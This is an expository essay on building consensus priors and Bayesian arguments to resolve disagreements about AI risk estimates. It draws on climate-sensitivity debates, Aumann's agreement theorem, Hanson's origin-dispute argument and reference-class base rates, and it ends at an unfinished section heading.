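# Shared priors for resolving disagreement about AI risk estimates

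## What a consensus prior is and how an argument is built on one

A prior is the probability that a person gives to a claim before considering a particular piece of evidence. The prior matters little once there is plenty of evidence, but when evidence is thin, two people can agree on what the same studies found and still reach very different conclusions because they started with different priors. Disputes over the risk from artificial intelligence (AI) are often like this, and the probabilities that researchers give for a catastrophe can differ by a factor of a hundred or more.

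One remedy is to argue from a consensus prior. The writer starts from a probability that a reasonable and somewhat detached researcher would accept, rather than from a private belief. The writer then adds the evidence piece by piece, states how strongly each piece bears on the claim, and works out what probability that researcher should end up with. The tools for this come from statistics, and climate science has a well-documented case of a prior that looked neutral but was not.

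### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule is the formula in probability theory for revising a probability in the light of evidence. It is easiest to use with odds. The odds on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 5% is the same as odds of 5 to 95, or 1:19. In this form the rule is a single multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

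The posterior is the probability of the claim after the evidence. The likelihood ratio is the number of times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. With H for the claim and E for the evidence, the same rule reads:

P(H given E) / P(not-H given E) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(E given H) / P(E given not-H)]

To turn odds of a:b back into a probability, divide a by a + b.

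Suppose a laboratory publishes a worrying test result. Everyone agrees that such a result had a 60% chance of appearing if some claim about AI is true and a 20% chance if it is false, so the likelihood ratio is 3. A worried reader who started at 5%, or odds of 1:19, multiplies those odds by 3 and gets 3:19, which is a probability of 3/22, or 13.6%. A doubtful reader who started at 0.1%, or odds of 1:999, gets 3:999, which is a probability of 0.3%.

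Both readers have reasoned correctly from the same evidence, but the worried reader's odds are still 52.6 times the doubtful reader's, because both multiplied their odds by the same number. The doubtful reader would need four independent results of this strength to pass the worried reader's starting probability (three would bring the doubtful reader to 2.6%, four to 7.5%). Very strong evidence would bring their probabilities closer together. With a likelihood ratio of 10,000, the worried reader would reach 99.8% and the doubtful reader 90.9%, a difference that would hardly matter for most decisions. Nobody in the debate over AI catastrophe has produced evidence that both sides rate anywhere near that strong, so the starting point still matters.

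### From personal priors to a shared one

Hildreth (1963) considered a version of this problem in *Bayesian Statisticians and Remote Clients*, where a statistician analyses an observation, a decision-maker holds a personal prior, and the two have difficulty exchanging information. He listed what the statistician might send. The odds form suggests one obvious option, the likelihood ratio. If the ratio is 3, every client can multiply their own odds by 3.

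A ministry deciding whether to restrict a technology needs a probability to act on, and a likelihood ratio without a prior does not yield one. But if a statistician supplies the prior, others can ask whose prior it is. Fienberg (2011), in *Bayesian Models and Methods in Public Policy and Government Settings*, recalls that from the 1950s on, many statisticians thought Bayesian methods improper in government work for this reason. He thinks the Bayesian framework is often the main way to answer the questions governments ask, and he points to the large growth in its use in government.

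To get past the dispute over objectivity and subjectivity, Gelman and Hennig (2017), in *Beyond subjective and objective in statistics*, proposed replacing the word "objectivity" with transparency, consensus, impartiality and correspondence to observable reality, and "subjectivity" with awareness of multiple perspectives and of context. These qualities can go together, whereas "objective" and "subjective" exclude each other by definition. The preprint, Gelman and Hennig (2015), explains what each requires of a researcher. Transparency means clear definitions and a full account of the reasoning and its limits. Consensus means taking account of relevant existing knowledge, following accepted rules where they are reasonable, and giving others grounds on which they could agree. Impartiality means a thorough look at competing theories and openness to criticism.

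A consensus prior applies these standards to the starting probability. An author chooses it because a reasonable, somewhat detached researcher would accept it as a starting point, whatever the author privately believes. This imagined researcher is the detached observer, who is competent, has no stake in the dispute, and has only a stated set of information.

A personal prior, by contrast, records how strongly one individual believes the claim. Having one is fine, and honest authors may want to disclose theirs, but arguing from it can make an argument less persuasive. Gelman and Hennig note that someone with a different prior may see a conclusion drawn from a personal one as irrelevant. If an author privately starts at 20% but argues from 1%, the argument loses some force but reaches readers who would have dismissed one that started at 20%.

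A consensus prior is also different from an average of opinions. The plain average of 5% and 0.1% is 2.55%, which neither reader believes or has given a reason for. The people whose opinions are averaged have usually seen the evidence already, so the result is closer to a mixture of posteriors than to a prior. An author may use a survey of opinions as one ground for a consensus prior, but must still defend the number. The parties only have to agree to reason from that number for the length of an argument, whereas the common prior of game theory, which Robert Aumann's agreement theorem assumes, requires that their beliefs actually derive from one distribution.

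In *Some discussions on the Read Paper* (Celeux, Jewson and colleagues, 2017), a set of replies to Gelman and Hennig, the statistician Christian Robert wrote that he did not see consensus as a necessary virtue. He also doubted that most users of statistics could or would spell out their assumptions, since many are unaware of them. Gelman and Hennig themselves concede that consensus can conflict with awareness of several perspectives, and that people can sometimes agree only that several views are legitimate. An honest search for a consensus prior on AI risk could therefore produce two or three priors instead of one.

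### Why a flat prior is not neutral

An author with no view could try to be neutral by spreading the probability evenly over all the possible values. Statisticians call this a flat or uniform prior, and it appears to favour none of the values.

Climate scientists tried it on climate sensitivity, the eventual warming that follows a doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide. Frame, Booth and colleagues (2005), in *Constraining climate forecasts*, examined how the choice of prior affects such estimates. They proposed making the prior uniform in whatever quantity the researcher wants to estimate. According to Nic Lewis, a critic of these estimates who commented under Annan (2013), *Yet more on uniform priors and the misinterpretation of p-values*, the study's prior was uniform from 0 to 20 degrees. Lewis also says that the 2007 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) restated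 another team's results using a uniform prior, which greatly increased the apparent probability of a high sensitivity.

Before any data is considered, a flat prior from 0 to 20 degrees puts 70% of the probability above 6 degrees, because 14 of the 20 degrees lie there. James Annan, a climate scientist, found that figure ridiculous. He proposed a Cauchy distribution (a single-peaked curve with long tails) instead, which puts 18% above 6 degrees, and he thought even this rather high. The share also depends on where the flat prior ends. It is 40% if the prior ends at 10 degrees and 94% if it ends at 100. Lewis gives the 5–95% range from the 2005 study as 1.2 to 11.8 degrees, and he considers the upper end greatly biased upwards.

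Annan and his colleague Julia Hargreaves had objected much earlier. In *Comment on Frame et al* (2006), they credited Frame et al with showing how strongly the prior can shape a result when observations are weak, then showed that the proposed remedy, a prior that is flat in the quantity of interest, contradicts itself. Suppose a positive quantity X is measured once, as 2 with a standard error of 0.5. With a flat prior on X, the probability that X exceeds 3 is 2.3%. If the quantity of interest is instead X⁴, the rule requires a prior that is flat in X⁴, and the probability that X⁴ exceeds 81 (3⁴) is 7.8%. But X exceeds 3 exactly when X⁴ exceeds 81, so the rule gives the same event two different probabilities.

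A prior that is flat in X⁴ is proportional to X³ when written in terms of X, so it favours large values of X. Every choice of scale has this problem, because a prior is only flat relative to a scale that someone has to choose.

Lewis agreed that the uniform prior was wrong for climate sensitivity, but for different reasons, and he did not accept Annan's interpretation of a prior. He treats a noninformative prior as a weighting that accounts for how much the data can reveal at different values of the unknown, and holds that it generally has no direct meaning as a probability. If the data depended linearly on the unknown, with symmetrical errors of a fixed size, a wide flat prior would add no information of its own. Data from the instrumental period do not meet those conditions. In some studies of that period, the errors are close to symmetrical in the reciprocal of sensitivity, so the prior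 should be flat in the reciprocal, which makes it proportional to 1/S² in terms of sensitivity S. If such a prior were read as a probability, which Lewis would not do, it would put about 12% above 6 degrees on a range of 1 to 20 degrees. Lewis also criticised the physics of the 2005 study in *Paper justifying AR4’s use of a uniform prior for estimating climate sensitivity* (2014). The study claimed that observations could not rule out a high sensitivity combined with a high uptake of heat by the oceans; Lewis replied that such cases would warm the oceans more than the observations allow.

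Annan's interpretation is safer for a consensus prior, because readers of a risk estimate will take the final number as a probability and act on it, and the posterior can be read that way only if the prior could be too. Leaving the prior unstated does not avoid this problem. *Bayesian deconstruction of climate sensitivity estimates using simple models* (Annan and Hargreaves, 2020) shows that many published estimates that seemed to rest on informal rules of thumb amount to a Bayesian analysis with an unstated prior.

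The same problem arises for claims that are simply true or false. An author who claims to know nothing about whether AI will cause human extinction might divide the probability evenly and say 50%. If the author instead lists three outcomes (extinction, a lesser catastrophe and neither), the same reasoning gives extinction a probability of one third, so the estimate depends on how the author divides up the outcomes.

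### The steps of the argument

An argument from a consensus prior has six steps, and each requires a different concession from an opponent. An invented case with the numbers used earlier illustrates the steps.

The author begins by stating a claim that somebody could later mark true or false. "AI is dangerous" is too vague, but an author could use "Before the end of 2035 an AI system, acting without instruction from any person, will cause an accident that a public inquiry finds to have killed at least a hundred people." The opponent has to agree that the claim captures their disagreement, because an author can otherwise establish a modest claim and then talk as though it were an alarming one. Extinction poses a special difficulty because nobody would be left to mark the claim true. Authors therefore tend to argue about earlier and smaller events, and an opponent may accept the conclusion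 about the small event while denying that it leads to the large one.

The next step is to specify the observer. In the invented case, this could be a statistician at the end of 2023 who knows the record of industrial accidents and of earlier automation, understands in outline how AI systems work, and has seen none of the disputed test results. The opponent concedes that it is fair to set aside some of their own knowledge temporarily, and that the author has chosen fairly what to set aside. Much can go wrong at this step without anyone noticing. If the observer knows about past false alarms over new technology but not about past disasters, the prior will be low before any argument has taken place.

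The author sets the prior only at this point, say at 5%, and gives the grounds for it, which may be the frequency of similar outcomes in past cases, a simple model, or the judgement of people with relevant knowledge. The opponent grants that 5% is a reasonable place to start, but need not believe it is the right estimate.

The grounds for a prior matter more than its value. Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, asks for a "paper trail" that leads from outside information to every choice in an analysis, including the prior. A researcher who says a treatment probably has an effect of a certain size is implicitly claiming that real effects in comparable studies are about that large, and must show that they are. Published results may not be enough to show this. Stuart Buck, whose exchange with Gelman prompted the discussion, observed that published effects are often inflated because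 striking results are more likely to be published, and Gelman agreed that a prior taken from biased estimates is a poor one.

Gelman's example is a trial in Jamaica in which help in early childhood appeared to raise adult earnings by 42%, with a margin of error that he simplifies to a range from 2% to 82%. Under a flat prior, the true effect is as likely to be 82% as 2%, which he calls ridiculous. He finds a prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points more plausible. Applying Bayes' rule with normal distributions then reduces the estimate to about 8%. Someone who wanted to make the programme look good could centre the prior on 20% instead. The estimate would then be about 24%, still well below the flat prior's 42%, and any reader could find the assumption in the methods section and challenge it. Jon Baron, a correspondent of Buck's who took part in the exchange,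 was less hopeful. He expected that readers might overlook a generous prior as they might any other assumption, and that enthusiasts for such programmes would call it fully justified. Baron has a point, since stating a prior openly does not ensure that anyone will challenge it. His concern applies more strongly to AI, where there is no long run of comparable trials to check a generous prior against.

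The likelihood ratios are the fourth matter to settle, and often the hardest. For each piece of evidence, the opponent must accept two probabilities, one for seeing it if the claim is true and one for seeing it if the claim is false. People who are sure of a claim tend to focus on the first and give less thought to the second, which a sceptic will contest. If the worrying test result had a 60% chance of appearing if the claim is true and a 50% chance if it is false, the ratio is 1.2, and the 5% prior rises only to 5.9%.

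When there are several pieces of evidence, the observer must calculate the ratio for each new piece given the earlier ones. If two independent results each have a ratio of 3, their combined ratio is 9, and the observer's estimate rises from 5% to 32%. If the second result is only another report of the same experiment, its ratio is 1, and the estimate stays at the 13.6% reached after the first result.

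The update itself is only arithmetic. It is useful because an opponent who has accepted everything so far but rejects the 13.6% must say which concession to withdraw, and this identifies the point of disagreement.

Last, the author checks whether the conclusion holds under other reasonable priors. What people know beforehand seldom determines a single number. A commenter on Gelman's *Philosophy of Bayesian statistics my reactions to Senn* (2012) observed that it leaves a range of priors, like those used in a sensitivity analysis. Annan also recommends such a range for climate sensitivity. In the invented case, a prior of 1% leads to a probability of 2.9%, and a prior of 10% leads to 25%. If the author had concluded that the probability exceeds 10%, that conclusion would hold for priors of 5% and 10% but fail for 1%.

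The author can also work out the prior at which the conclusion changes. If the likelihood ratio is 3, a posterior probability of 10% (odds of 1:9) requires prior odds of 1:27, so the break-even prior is about 3.6%. If the author reports this figure, an opponent needs to decide only whether a reasonable observer would start above or below it. Analysts in medicine and other fields run the same check with a deliberately sceptical prior and an enthusiastic one. In his reply to Gelman and Hennig, Gilles Celeux warned that once a model is at all complex, transparency requires deep and laborious sensitivity analyses. The argument still depends on the opponent accepting a limit on which priors are reasonable, because a determined sceptic can always propose a prior low enough to outweigh any finite body of evidence. That prior needs justifying as much as the author's did.

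### Counting each piece of evidence once

The information given to the observer must exclude the evidence the author plans to present. Otherwise the author counts that evidence twice, first in the prior and again in the likelihood ratio.

Suppose that the 5% in the invented case came from experts who had already read the worrying test result and raised their estimates because of it. With a likelihood ratio of 3, their odds before the result must have been a third of 1:19, or 1:57, which is a probability of 1.7%. The 5% is then already the correct posterior. An author who treats it as a prior and multiplies the odds by 3 gets 13.6%, which counts the test twice, and readers could not detect the mistake from the final arithmetic.

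Annan writes that many climate analyses use data that earlier analyses had already used in some form, which can make it hard to work out exactly what the prior is. He remarks that if scientists already agree that climate sensitivity probably lies between 1.5 and 4.5 degrees, most of the papers said to constrain it with observations have added essentially nothing.

A partial cure is to base the prior on opinions from before the data existed, since the data cannot have influenced them. A contributor to the discussion under Annan's 2013 post made this point and credited Annan with following the rule for climate sensitivity, starting with Svante Arrhenius's nineteenth-century estimate and working forward to the point where the data began. The rule is harder to apply to AI because new evidence arrives every few months, experts follow it closely, and people who have seen a result cannot easily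 say what they would have thought without it. Older surveys and forecasts with a recorded date are therefore more useful for this purpose than a new questionnaire that asks people to forget what they have seen.

The way a committee works can create the problem. *The Prior* (2017), a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, describes a group of experts who met to build an index for scoring cases. They judged invented cases by eye, compared those judgements with the scores from a draft index, and then revised the variables, the scoring and the judgements until they agreed on a tentative index. This is a sensible way to reach agreement, but because the group adjusted the index and its judgements to fit each other, a close match between them is not independent evidence that the index is right. An author who cited both would be counting the same opinions twice.

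The opposite error is to leave evidence out entirely. An author who leaves a well-known fact out of the observer's prior to make it look neutral must include that fact later as evidence. Annan distinguishes between what a study would imply if one knew nothing else and what one should believe given everything one knows. He thinks that people who use climate estimates want the second. To provide it, an analyst must either treat each piece of knowledge explicitly as data or include it in the prior.

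### Capability estimates and risk estimates

How well an argument from a consensus prior works depends on whether the claim is about capability or risk. A capability estimate is about what an AI system can do or help a person do, such as finding a flaw in software. A risk estimate is about how likely a harmful outcome is, up to and including human extinction. People easily shift between the two in public debate, because a startling capability makes a harm easier to picture.

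For a simple kind of misuse, the probability of harm is the product of three probabilities: that a system has the capability, that somebody uses it for harm if it does, and that defences then fail. Suppose, again for illustration, that these are 50%, 10% and 10%, which makes the risk 0.5%. If a decisive test then shows that the system has the capability, the 50% becomes 100% and the risk rises to 1%. The test settles the capability question but only doubles the estimated risk, and two people who disagreed about the other two probabilities by a factor of fifty still do. A test can also change those probabilities, for instance by showing that a defence is weak, but somebody has to make that case separately.

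Priors about AI capabilities are also easier to check than priors about human extinction from AI. Gelman and Hennig point out that analysts in many applications estimate priors from the frequencies in data, and that one can test a prior against observations when it describes many cases. Such a test has little power when there is only one case. Developers regularly release new models and evaluators set them many tasks, so a badly wrong prior about capabilities will become apparent within months. A prior for extinction describes one case, which has not happened, and researchers may never learn whether 5% or 0.1% was the better starting point.

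## Whether rational people must share a prior

An author who argues from a consensus prior asks readers to set their own priors aside temporarily. Some economists and philosophers go further and argue that rational people cannot have different priors. On their view, two people with the same information must give every claim the same probability. If a worried researcher puts the risk at 5% and a doubtful one puts it at 0.1%, then either they have different information or at least one of them has made a mistake.

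### Aumann's theorem

The best-known result in this debate comes from game theory. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) proved that if two people have the same prior and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal.

Aumann's theorem requires a common prior, meaning that before learning anything both people give the same probability to every possible state of the world. Each person then learns something, perhaps different from what the other learns, and updates by Bayes' rule. Their posteriors must also be common knowledge, which means that each knows the other's posterior, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end. Aumann thought that two people who tell each other their posteriors, and trust each other, meet this condition. Neither has to know the other's evidence.

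Aumann's example shows why common knowledge matters. There are four equally likely states, numbered 1 to 4, and the event is that the true state is 1 or 4. A can tell {1,2} from {3,4}, and B can tell {1,2,3} from {4}. If the true state is 1, A knows only that it is 1 or 2 and gives the event a probability of 1/2, while B knows only that it is 1, 2 or 3 and gives it 1/3.

Each can work out the other's number, yet the numbers differ. The theorem does not apply because the numbers are not common knowledge. B cannot rule out state 3, in which A would not know whether B's number was 1/3 or 1.

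The two now take turns announcing their probabilities. A announces 1/2, and B learns nothing from this because A would announce 1/2 in any of the four states. B then announces 1/3. B would have announced 1 in state 4, so this announcement rules out state 4, which A had already ruled out. A therefore announces 1/2 again. In state 3, A would have worked out the state from B's announcement and switched to 0. B can therefore rule out state 3, which leaves states 1 and 2, and B moves to 1/2.

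The proof of the theorem is short. If A's probability for an event is common knowledge, there is a set of states that both people know contains the true one, and A's probability would be the same number, q, whatever A had learned within that set. The event's probability given the whole set is a weighted average of A's probabilities over its parts, so it is also q. By the same reasoning, it equals B's probability. Since both people use the same prior, the event has only one probability given that set, so A's and B's probabilities must match.

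### How long agreement takes

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved in *We Can't Disagree Forever* (1982) that taking turns in this way always ends in agreement if the number of possible states is finite. Each announcement that surprises the listener rules out at least one state, so the surprises must eventually stop. Once no announcement could surprise anyone, the numbers are common knowledge and Aumann's theorem applies.

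Two people can agree on a probability without having used everything they know. Suppose two fair coins are tossed, A sees one and B sees the other, and both estimate the probability that the coins match. Each will keep announcing 1/2, although they would know the answer if they told each other what they saw. Two researchers who agree on a probability of catastrophe may also have left evidence unused, so they should exchange reasons as well as numbers.

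*The Complexity of Agreement*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, proves that two people with a common prior need at most on the order of 1/(δε²) messages to bring their estimates within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ. The bound does not depend on how much either person knows, and it still holds if each message is only a two-bit summary of the speaker's estimate. Aaronson had suspected that such conversations might be absurdly long, and that this could explain why honest people still disagree.

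With ε and δ both at 0.1, the formula gives 1,000 messages, up to a constant factor. But ε is an absolute difference, so it works poorly for small probabilities. The worried reader at 5% and the doubtful reader at 0.1% are only 4.9 percentage points apart, so with ε at 0.05 they count as agreeing before exchanging any messages. Bringing them within a tenth of a percentage point, with δ still at 0.1, raises the figure to ten million.

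Aaronson also describes a consequence of sharing a prior that helps show whether a real dispute is of this kind. Bob gives a 5% chance that someone will build useful quantum computers by 2050, and Alice gives 90%. If they share a prior, Alice should expect Bob's estimate to be 90% on average once he has heard hers. He might end up at 85% or 95%, but she cannot predict that he will stay below her. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, observes that people regularly do predict which side of their own estimate another person will stay on, in laboratory experiments and in ordinary life. A worried researcher who tells a doubtful colleague that her estimate is 5% rarely expects the colleague to move to about 5%.

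### Why announcements cannot create a common prior

All of these results assume a common prior and cannot produce one. A small change to the four-state example shows why. A still starts with 25% for each state, but B now starts with 10% for state 1, 40% for state 2, and 25% each for states 3 and 4. Each knows the other's prior. They can tell the same states apart as before, and the true state is still 1.

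A announces 1/2. B now announces 2/15 (10% divided by 75%), which rules out state 4 as before. A repeats 1/2, which rules out state 3. Both then know only that the state is 1 or 2. They have the same information, but A's probability is 1/2 and B's is 1/5 because their priors still differ. Each can predict the other's number, so further announcements would change nothing.

Aumann recognized this limit, writing that reconciling probabilities makes sense when people are implicitly exchanging information, but not when they have "innate" differences in priors. Cowen and Hanson's *Are Disagreements Honest?* reviews both the research on agreeing to disagree and the arguments over whether rational priors can differ, because the research depends so heavily on those arguments.

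Many people treat the theorem as a reason to reject common priors. Stephen Morris surveyed the arguments on both sides in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory* (1995). He thought perhaps the most compelling argument against common priors was that people who had them could never publicly disagree, even if they began with different information. Apparently rational people publicly disagree all the time, so he argued that a theory that assumes common priors will miss important features of the world. Aumann reports the opposing view of the game theorist John Harsanyi, that people who have always had exactly the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities.

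Aumann accepted that his theorem might count as evidence against Harsanyi, but did not think it conclusive. People who respect each other's intelligence may still suspect each other of systematic bias, such as ignoring unpleasant information. The philosopher Harvey Lederman, in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, found a further gap in the backwards argument. Aumann's proof relies on four assumptions that the usual statement of the theorem leaves out:

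- both people commonly know which prior they share;
- they commonly know that each of them updates by Bayes' rule;
- they commonly know that anyone who knows something also knows that they know it;
- they commonly know that each of them updates only on truths.

Lederman weakens these assumptions one at a time and, for each, constructs cases in which people with a common prior knowingly disagree. The first kind of case is the easiest to imagine in a dispute over AI. Two researchers might have the same prior while each suspects that the other's is different. Neither can then infer the other's evidence from their announced estimate, because an estimate of 5% could reflect alarming evidence or just a high prior. Public disagreement about AI risk is therefore weak evidence that the parties have different priors.

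### Hanson's argument from the origins of priors

Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, argued for common priors differently, by asking what one person can consistently believe about where their own prior came from.

Hanson's first premise is that every prior has a cause, and that its holder can reason about that cause. Someone who firmly believes that fleas sing might learn that the belief came from an experiment that altered people's brains to give them odd beliefs. Keeping the belief would then seem irrational. Standard Bayesian models can't represent such reasoning, because everyone in them is certain of everyone's prior. Hanson therefore imagines an earlier version of each person, the "pre-agent", who does not yet know which priors people will receive. The pre-agent's probabilities, called the pre-prior, cover both the state of the world and who gets which prior.

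One objection is that nobody was ever a pre-agent, and that people learn about genetics and upbringing long after they acquire a prior. Hanson replies that his results still hold if the pre-agent takes any chosen background information for granted, including present-day genetics.

Deciding what counts as a prior is harder. A reader of his later post asked whether two witnesses' impressions of a passing car might be priors, and received the reply "Priors don't come from experience." In this strict sense, the 5% and 0.1% estimates in the AI debate are hardly priors, since both depend on years of reading and work. Hanson's argument applies only to the difference that would remain after both people had accounted for everything they had learned. Aaronson extends this reasoning to childhood. If different kindergarten teachers caused the difference, the two people had the same prior before kindergarten,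 and their later priors are really posteriors. Following Cowen and Hanson, he then asks whether DNA could encode a difference in priors.

The second premise is a consistency condition that Hanson calls pre-rationality. A person's prior must equal what their pre-prior would give after learning who received which prior. For any event E:

pre-prior probability of E, given everyone's priors = the person's own prior probability of E

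The right-hand side does not include anyone else's prior, so once the pre-agent knows which prior this person received, learning other people's priors cannot change the probability of any event. The person has to believe that their own prior is connected to how the world is, and that other people's priors provide no additional information.

Suppose the 5% and the 0.1% are priors in the strict sense. The worried reader's pre-agent must give catastrophe a 5% chance on learning that the worried reader received the high prior and the doubtful reader the low one. If the priors had been swapped, the pre-agent would have to give catastrophe a 0.1% chance. The worried reader is therefore committed to believing that a swap of two people's priors would have been evidence that an AI catastrophe was fifty times less likely.

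*Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* calls Hanson's paper "not clearly right" but worth careful thought. One reason for doubt is that the pre-prior must have come from somewhere too, and justifying each prior by an earlier one would never end. A critic may therefore ask why a person should not stop at the prior they have. Hanson's defenders can answer that he asks only for consistency, and that the singing fleas case shows why consistency matters. Even so, the condition does not specify whether a person who violates it should change their prior or their beliefs about where it came from.

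The last premise is that the processes that form priors work the same way for everyone. Under Mendel's rules, a brother and sister would have the same chance of inheriting a gene for optimism, whether or not optimism was justified. Hanson thinks culture is similar, since standard theories do not suggest that some children are better than others at picking out the truest parts of what adults pass on. Anyone who accepts all three premises must give up a distinctive prior. Evolution may have fitted the average human prior to the world, but that would not justify differences between people's priors.

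This premise is the easiest to reject, because someone could sincerely believe that their upbringing or tradition produces better starting beliefs than other people's. Hanson does not require everyone to have the same pre-prior, so this person can satisfy pre-rationality and still disagree with others. The disagreement is then about where their priors came from, which Hanson calls an origin dispute.

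That can still be progress. Suppose a worried researcher says that people who have worked in computer security learn to expect systems to fail. The researcher can present what those people have observed to a doubtful colleague as evidence. But if the researcher can say only "I have always been more pessimistic than others", Hanson's argument is a good reason for the researcher to distrust that pessimism.

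### One rational answer or several

Philosophers discuss a broader version of the question, which is whether a given body of evidence permits only one fully rational attitude to a claim. Defenders of the uniqueness thesis think it does, while permissivists think it sometimes permits several. Lederman states a Bayesian form of uniqueness, in which fully rational people always have the probabilities that result from updating the same prior on their own evidence.

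The best argument for uniqueness is that permissivism makes belief arbitrary. If a person knows that the evidence permits estimates of both 5% and 0.1%, it is hard to see what reason they could give for their own estimate that would not equally support the other. Aaronson illustrates the worry by suggesting that, for all anyone knows, an accident at birth could have switched their prior with somebody else's. Permissivists can reply that people form estimates by standards for weighing evidence, and that a person who trusts their own standards is not choosing arbitrarily. But this reply is less convincing once the person admits that other standards are equally rational.

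The case for permissivism starts with people who disagree even though they seem to have done everything right. Scientists may discuss a theory for decades and still have different degrees of confidence in it. Jurors may sincerely debate a verdict after a long trial and remain divided. Few observers would call all but one of them irrational. Lederman defends uniqueness, but he also declines to call them irrational, because it would then be unclear whom "rational" could describe. He argues that such people could share a prior and still disagree, since they may not meet the unstated conditions of Aumann's proof.

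Permissivists can also point to rules that seem too vague to determine an exact prior. Many people think that a claim deserves a lower prior the more separate assumptions it requires, but there is no obvious way to decide how much lower. Suppose one researcher halves the probability for each extra assumption and another divides it by three. For a claim with six extra assumptions, the first divides by 64 and the second by 729, so their priors differ by a factor of about 11. Both follow the same sensible rule, and it would be odd to call either irrational over the size of the penalty.

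Lederman mentions two intermediate positions. One is a version of uniqueness in which the evidence fixes a set of probabilities instead of a single one. The other is a moderate version in which particular groups share a prior within particular subjects, as scientists might after similar training. Estimates of AI risk come from machine-learning researchers, economists and generalist forecasters, among others, who have had no common training of that kind. Even if the moderate version is true of specialists in one field, it gives little reason to expect a shared prior among them.

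### The cost of agreeing from different priors

People who start from different priors might try to build a common one by talking. Aran Nayebi, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, has studied how hard this is as part of a theory of how humans and AI systems could come to agree on objectives. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) introduced the framework, and *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) gives a later version of the results.

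The main theorem drops the common prior and states an upper limit on the number of messages. For N parties, M separate questions and D possible states of the world per question, they need at most on the order of

MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²)

messages, where ε and δ again measure how close the agreement is and how often it may fail. For two people and one question, this reduces to D + 1/(ε²δ²). The D is the price of lacking a common prior, and it can be enormous. If the state of the world consists of the answers to 20 yes-or-no questions, D is about a million, and with 40 such questions it is about a trillion.

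Nayebi derives the first term by arguing that while the parties still disagree, one of them must receive a surprising message within about N messages and can then tell more states apart. Each of the N parties can make at most about D such distinctions, which gives N²D messages for each question. Eventually their posteriors become compatible with a common prior, and the parties adopt it and continue as in Aaronson's setting.

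One step in this argument is doubtful. In the altered four-state example, A and B have identical information but end up at 1/2 and 1/5. No message can surprise either of them, and no single prior would produce both numbers. The upper limit therefore seems to need another condition, for example that the parties can keep learning facts that separate the remaining states, or that they are willing to replace their priors. The limit does not establish that conversation alone will bring the worried and doubtful readers to agree.

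Nayebi also proves lower limits, which are amounts of communication that some cases cannot do without. The most general is on the order of MN² log(1/ε) bits. It applies to every method of communicating, but the distance between the parties' priors does not appear in it. That distance, written ν, is the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities that two priors give to each state. It enters only when Nayebi restricts the method. If each message can shift probabilities by only a limited factor, and the parties first build a common prior by a particular procedure, the worst case requires on the order of

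MN²[Dν + log(1/ε)]

bits. For the worried and doubtful readers, ν is 0.098 if they differ only over the probability of catastrophe, since they are 0.049 apart on catastrophe and 0.049 apart on its absence. With a million states, Dν is then 98,000, while log(1/ε) is only about 10 for agreement to within a tenth of a percentage point. Under these restrictions, building the common prior can account for nearly all of the cost. Nobody has shown that this holds for every way of reaching agreement.

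These figures assume parties with unlimited computing power. For parties with limited computing power, Nayebi considers a procedure in which they imitate ideal Bayesians closely enough that an observer could hardly tell the difference. By his formula, even two parties with a common prior and very loose standards of agreement would need far more computing steps than there are atoms in the universe. Nobody could follow this procedure in practice, though a better one might need far fewer steps.

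In a June 2026 talk, Nayebi concluded that, in practice, people should choose a small set of objectives for AI systems instead of trying to encode all human values. A similar lesson applies to disputes about risk. Two people who try to reconcile their whole views of the future have to consider a vast number of states, but they have to consider far fewer if they discuss only whether a particular kind of accident will happen before a particular date.

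### A shared prior that nobody can write down

Even if Hanson is right that rational priors must be common, his argument does not determine what the common prior is. A person who decides that nature could just as easily have given them the other person's prior learns that they should not favour their own number, but not whether to move to the other person's number, to one in between, or to something else.

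Hanson does not regard this as a defect. He points out that people can hold that rational people have the same prior without being able to write it down, just as they can insist that the probabilities of a claim and its negation add up to 1 without having a formula for either. If two people have discussed everything they know about AI, and one still puts the risk at 5% and the other at 0.1%, then on Hanson's view at least one of them is wrong, though neither can tell from the argument which.

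The debate over whether rational people must share a prior gives little help to a ministry that needs a probability to act on. If permissivism is true, the ministry has to choose among several rational priors, and if uniqueness is true, only one is rational but nobody can look it up. In both cases, an author who argues from a prior of 1% still has to defend that number.

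## Building a prior from comparable past cases

An author who argues from a prior of 1% can defend it by showing how often similar things have happened before. A city that wants to know whether its new tram line will open late can look at how many earlier lines did. The earlier lines form a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the new one to help predict it. If 12 of 20 lines opened late, the base rate (how often the outcome occurred in the class) is 60%, and the city can start from that figure before considering anything special about its own project.

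This method suits a consensus prior because a doubtful reader can check the count without trusting the author's judgement. Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo wrote in 1993 that estimates from past cases are much more likely to be realistic than estimates built from the details of the case at hand, if people apply both methods with equal skill. Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, found that the best forecasters typically start from a base rate and then adjust it. But that advice comes from questions whose answers eventually became known. Human extinction from AI has no precedent, so an author has to use cases that resemble it only in part.

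### From a count to a probability

The person building the prior first chooses one or more reference classes and writes a rule for what belongs in each. The rule should be clear enough that someone else could apply it and get the same list. The person then counts the members and how many of them had the outcome. The outcome needs a definition too, since a tram line that opened two days after the planned date might or might not count as late.

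Rates from different classes often cover different periods, so the author converts them to a common time span. If an event has the same probability r of happening each year, the probability that it happens at least once in T years is

1 − (1 − r)^T

A yearly probability of 0.1% becomes 4.9% over fifty years, but some rates aren't naturally yearly. The chance that a new drug is dangerous applies once per drug, so an author who uses drugs as a reference class has to decide whether AI is more like a single trial or a hazard that returns every year.

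Finally, the author gives each class a weight and combines the rates into one number. Readers can compare that number with other people's only if they know what it covers. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a single extinction probability can be informative when its time horizon, evidence, endpoint and assumptions about deployment are clear, and estimates that appear to conflict may concern different circumstances.

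### Freitas-Groff's reference classes

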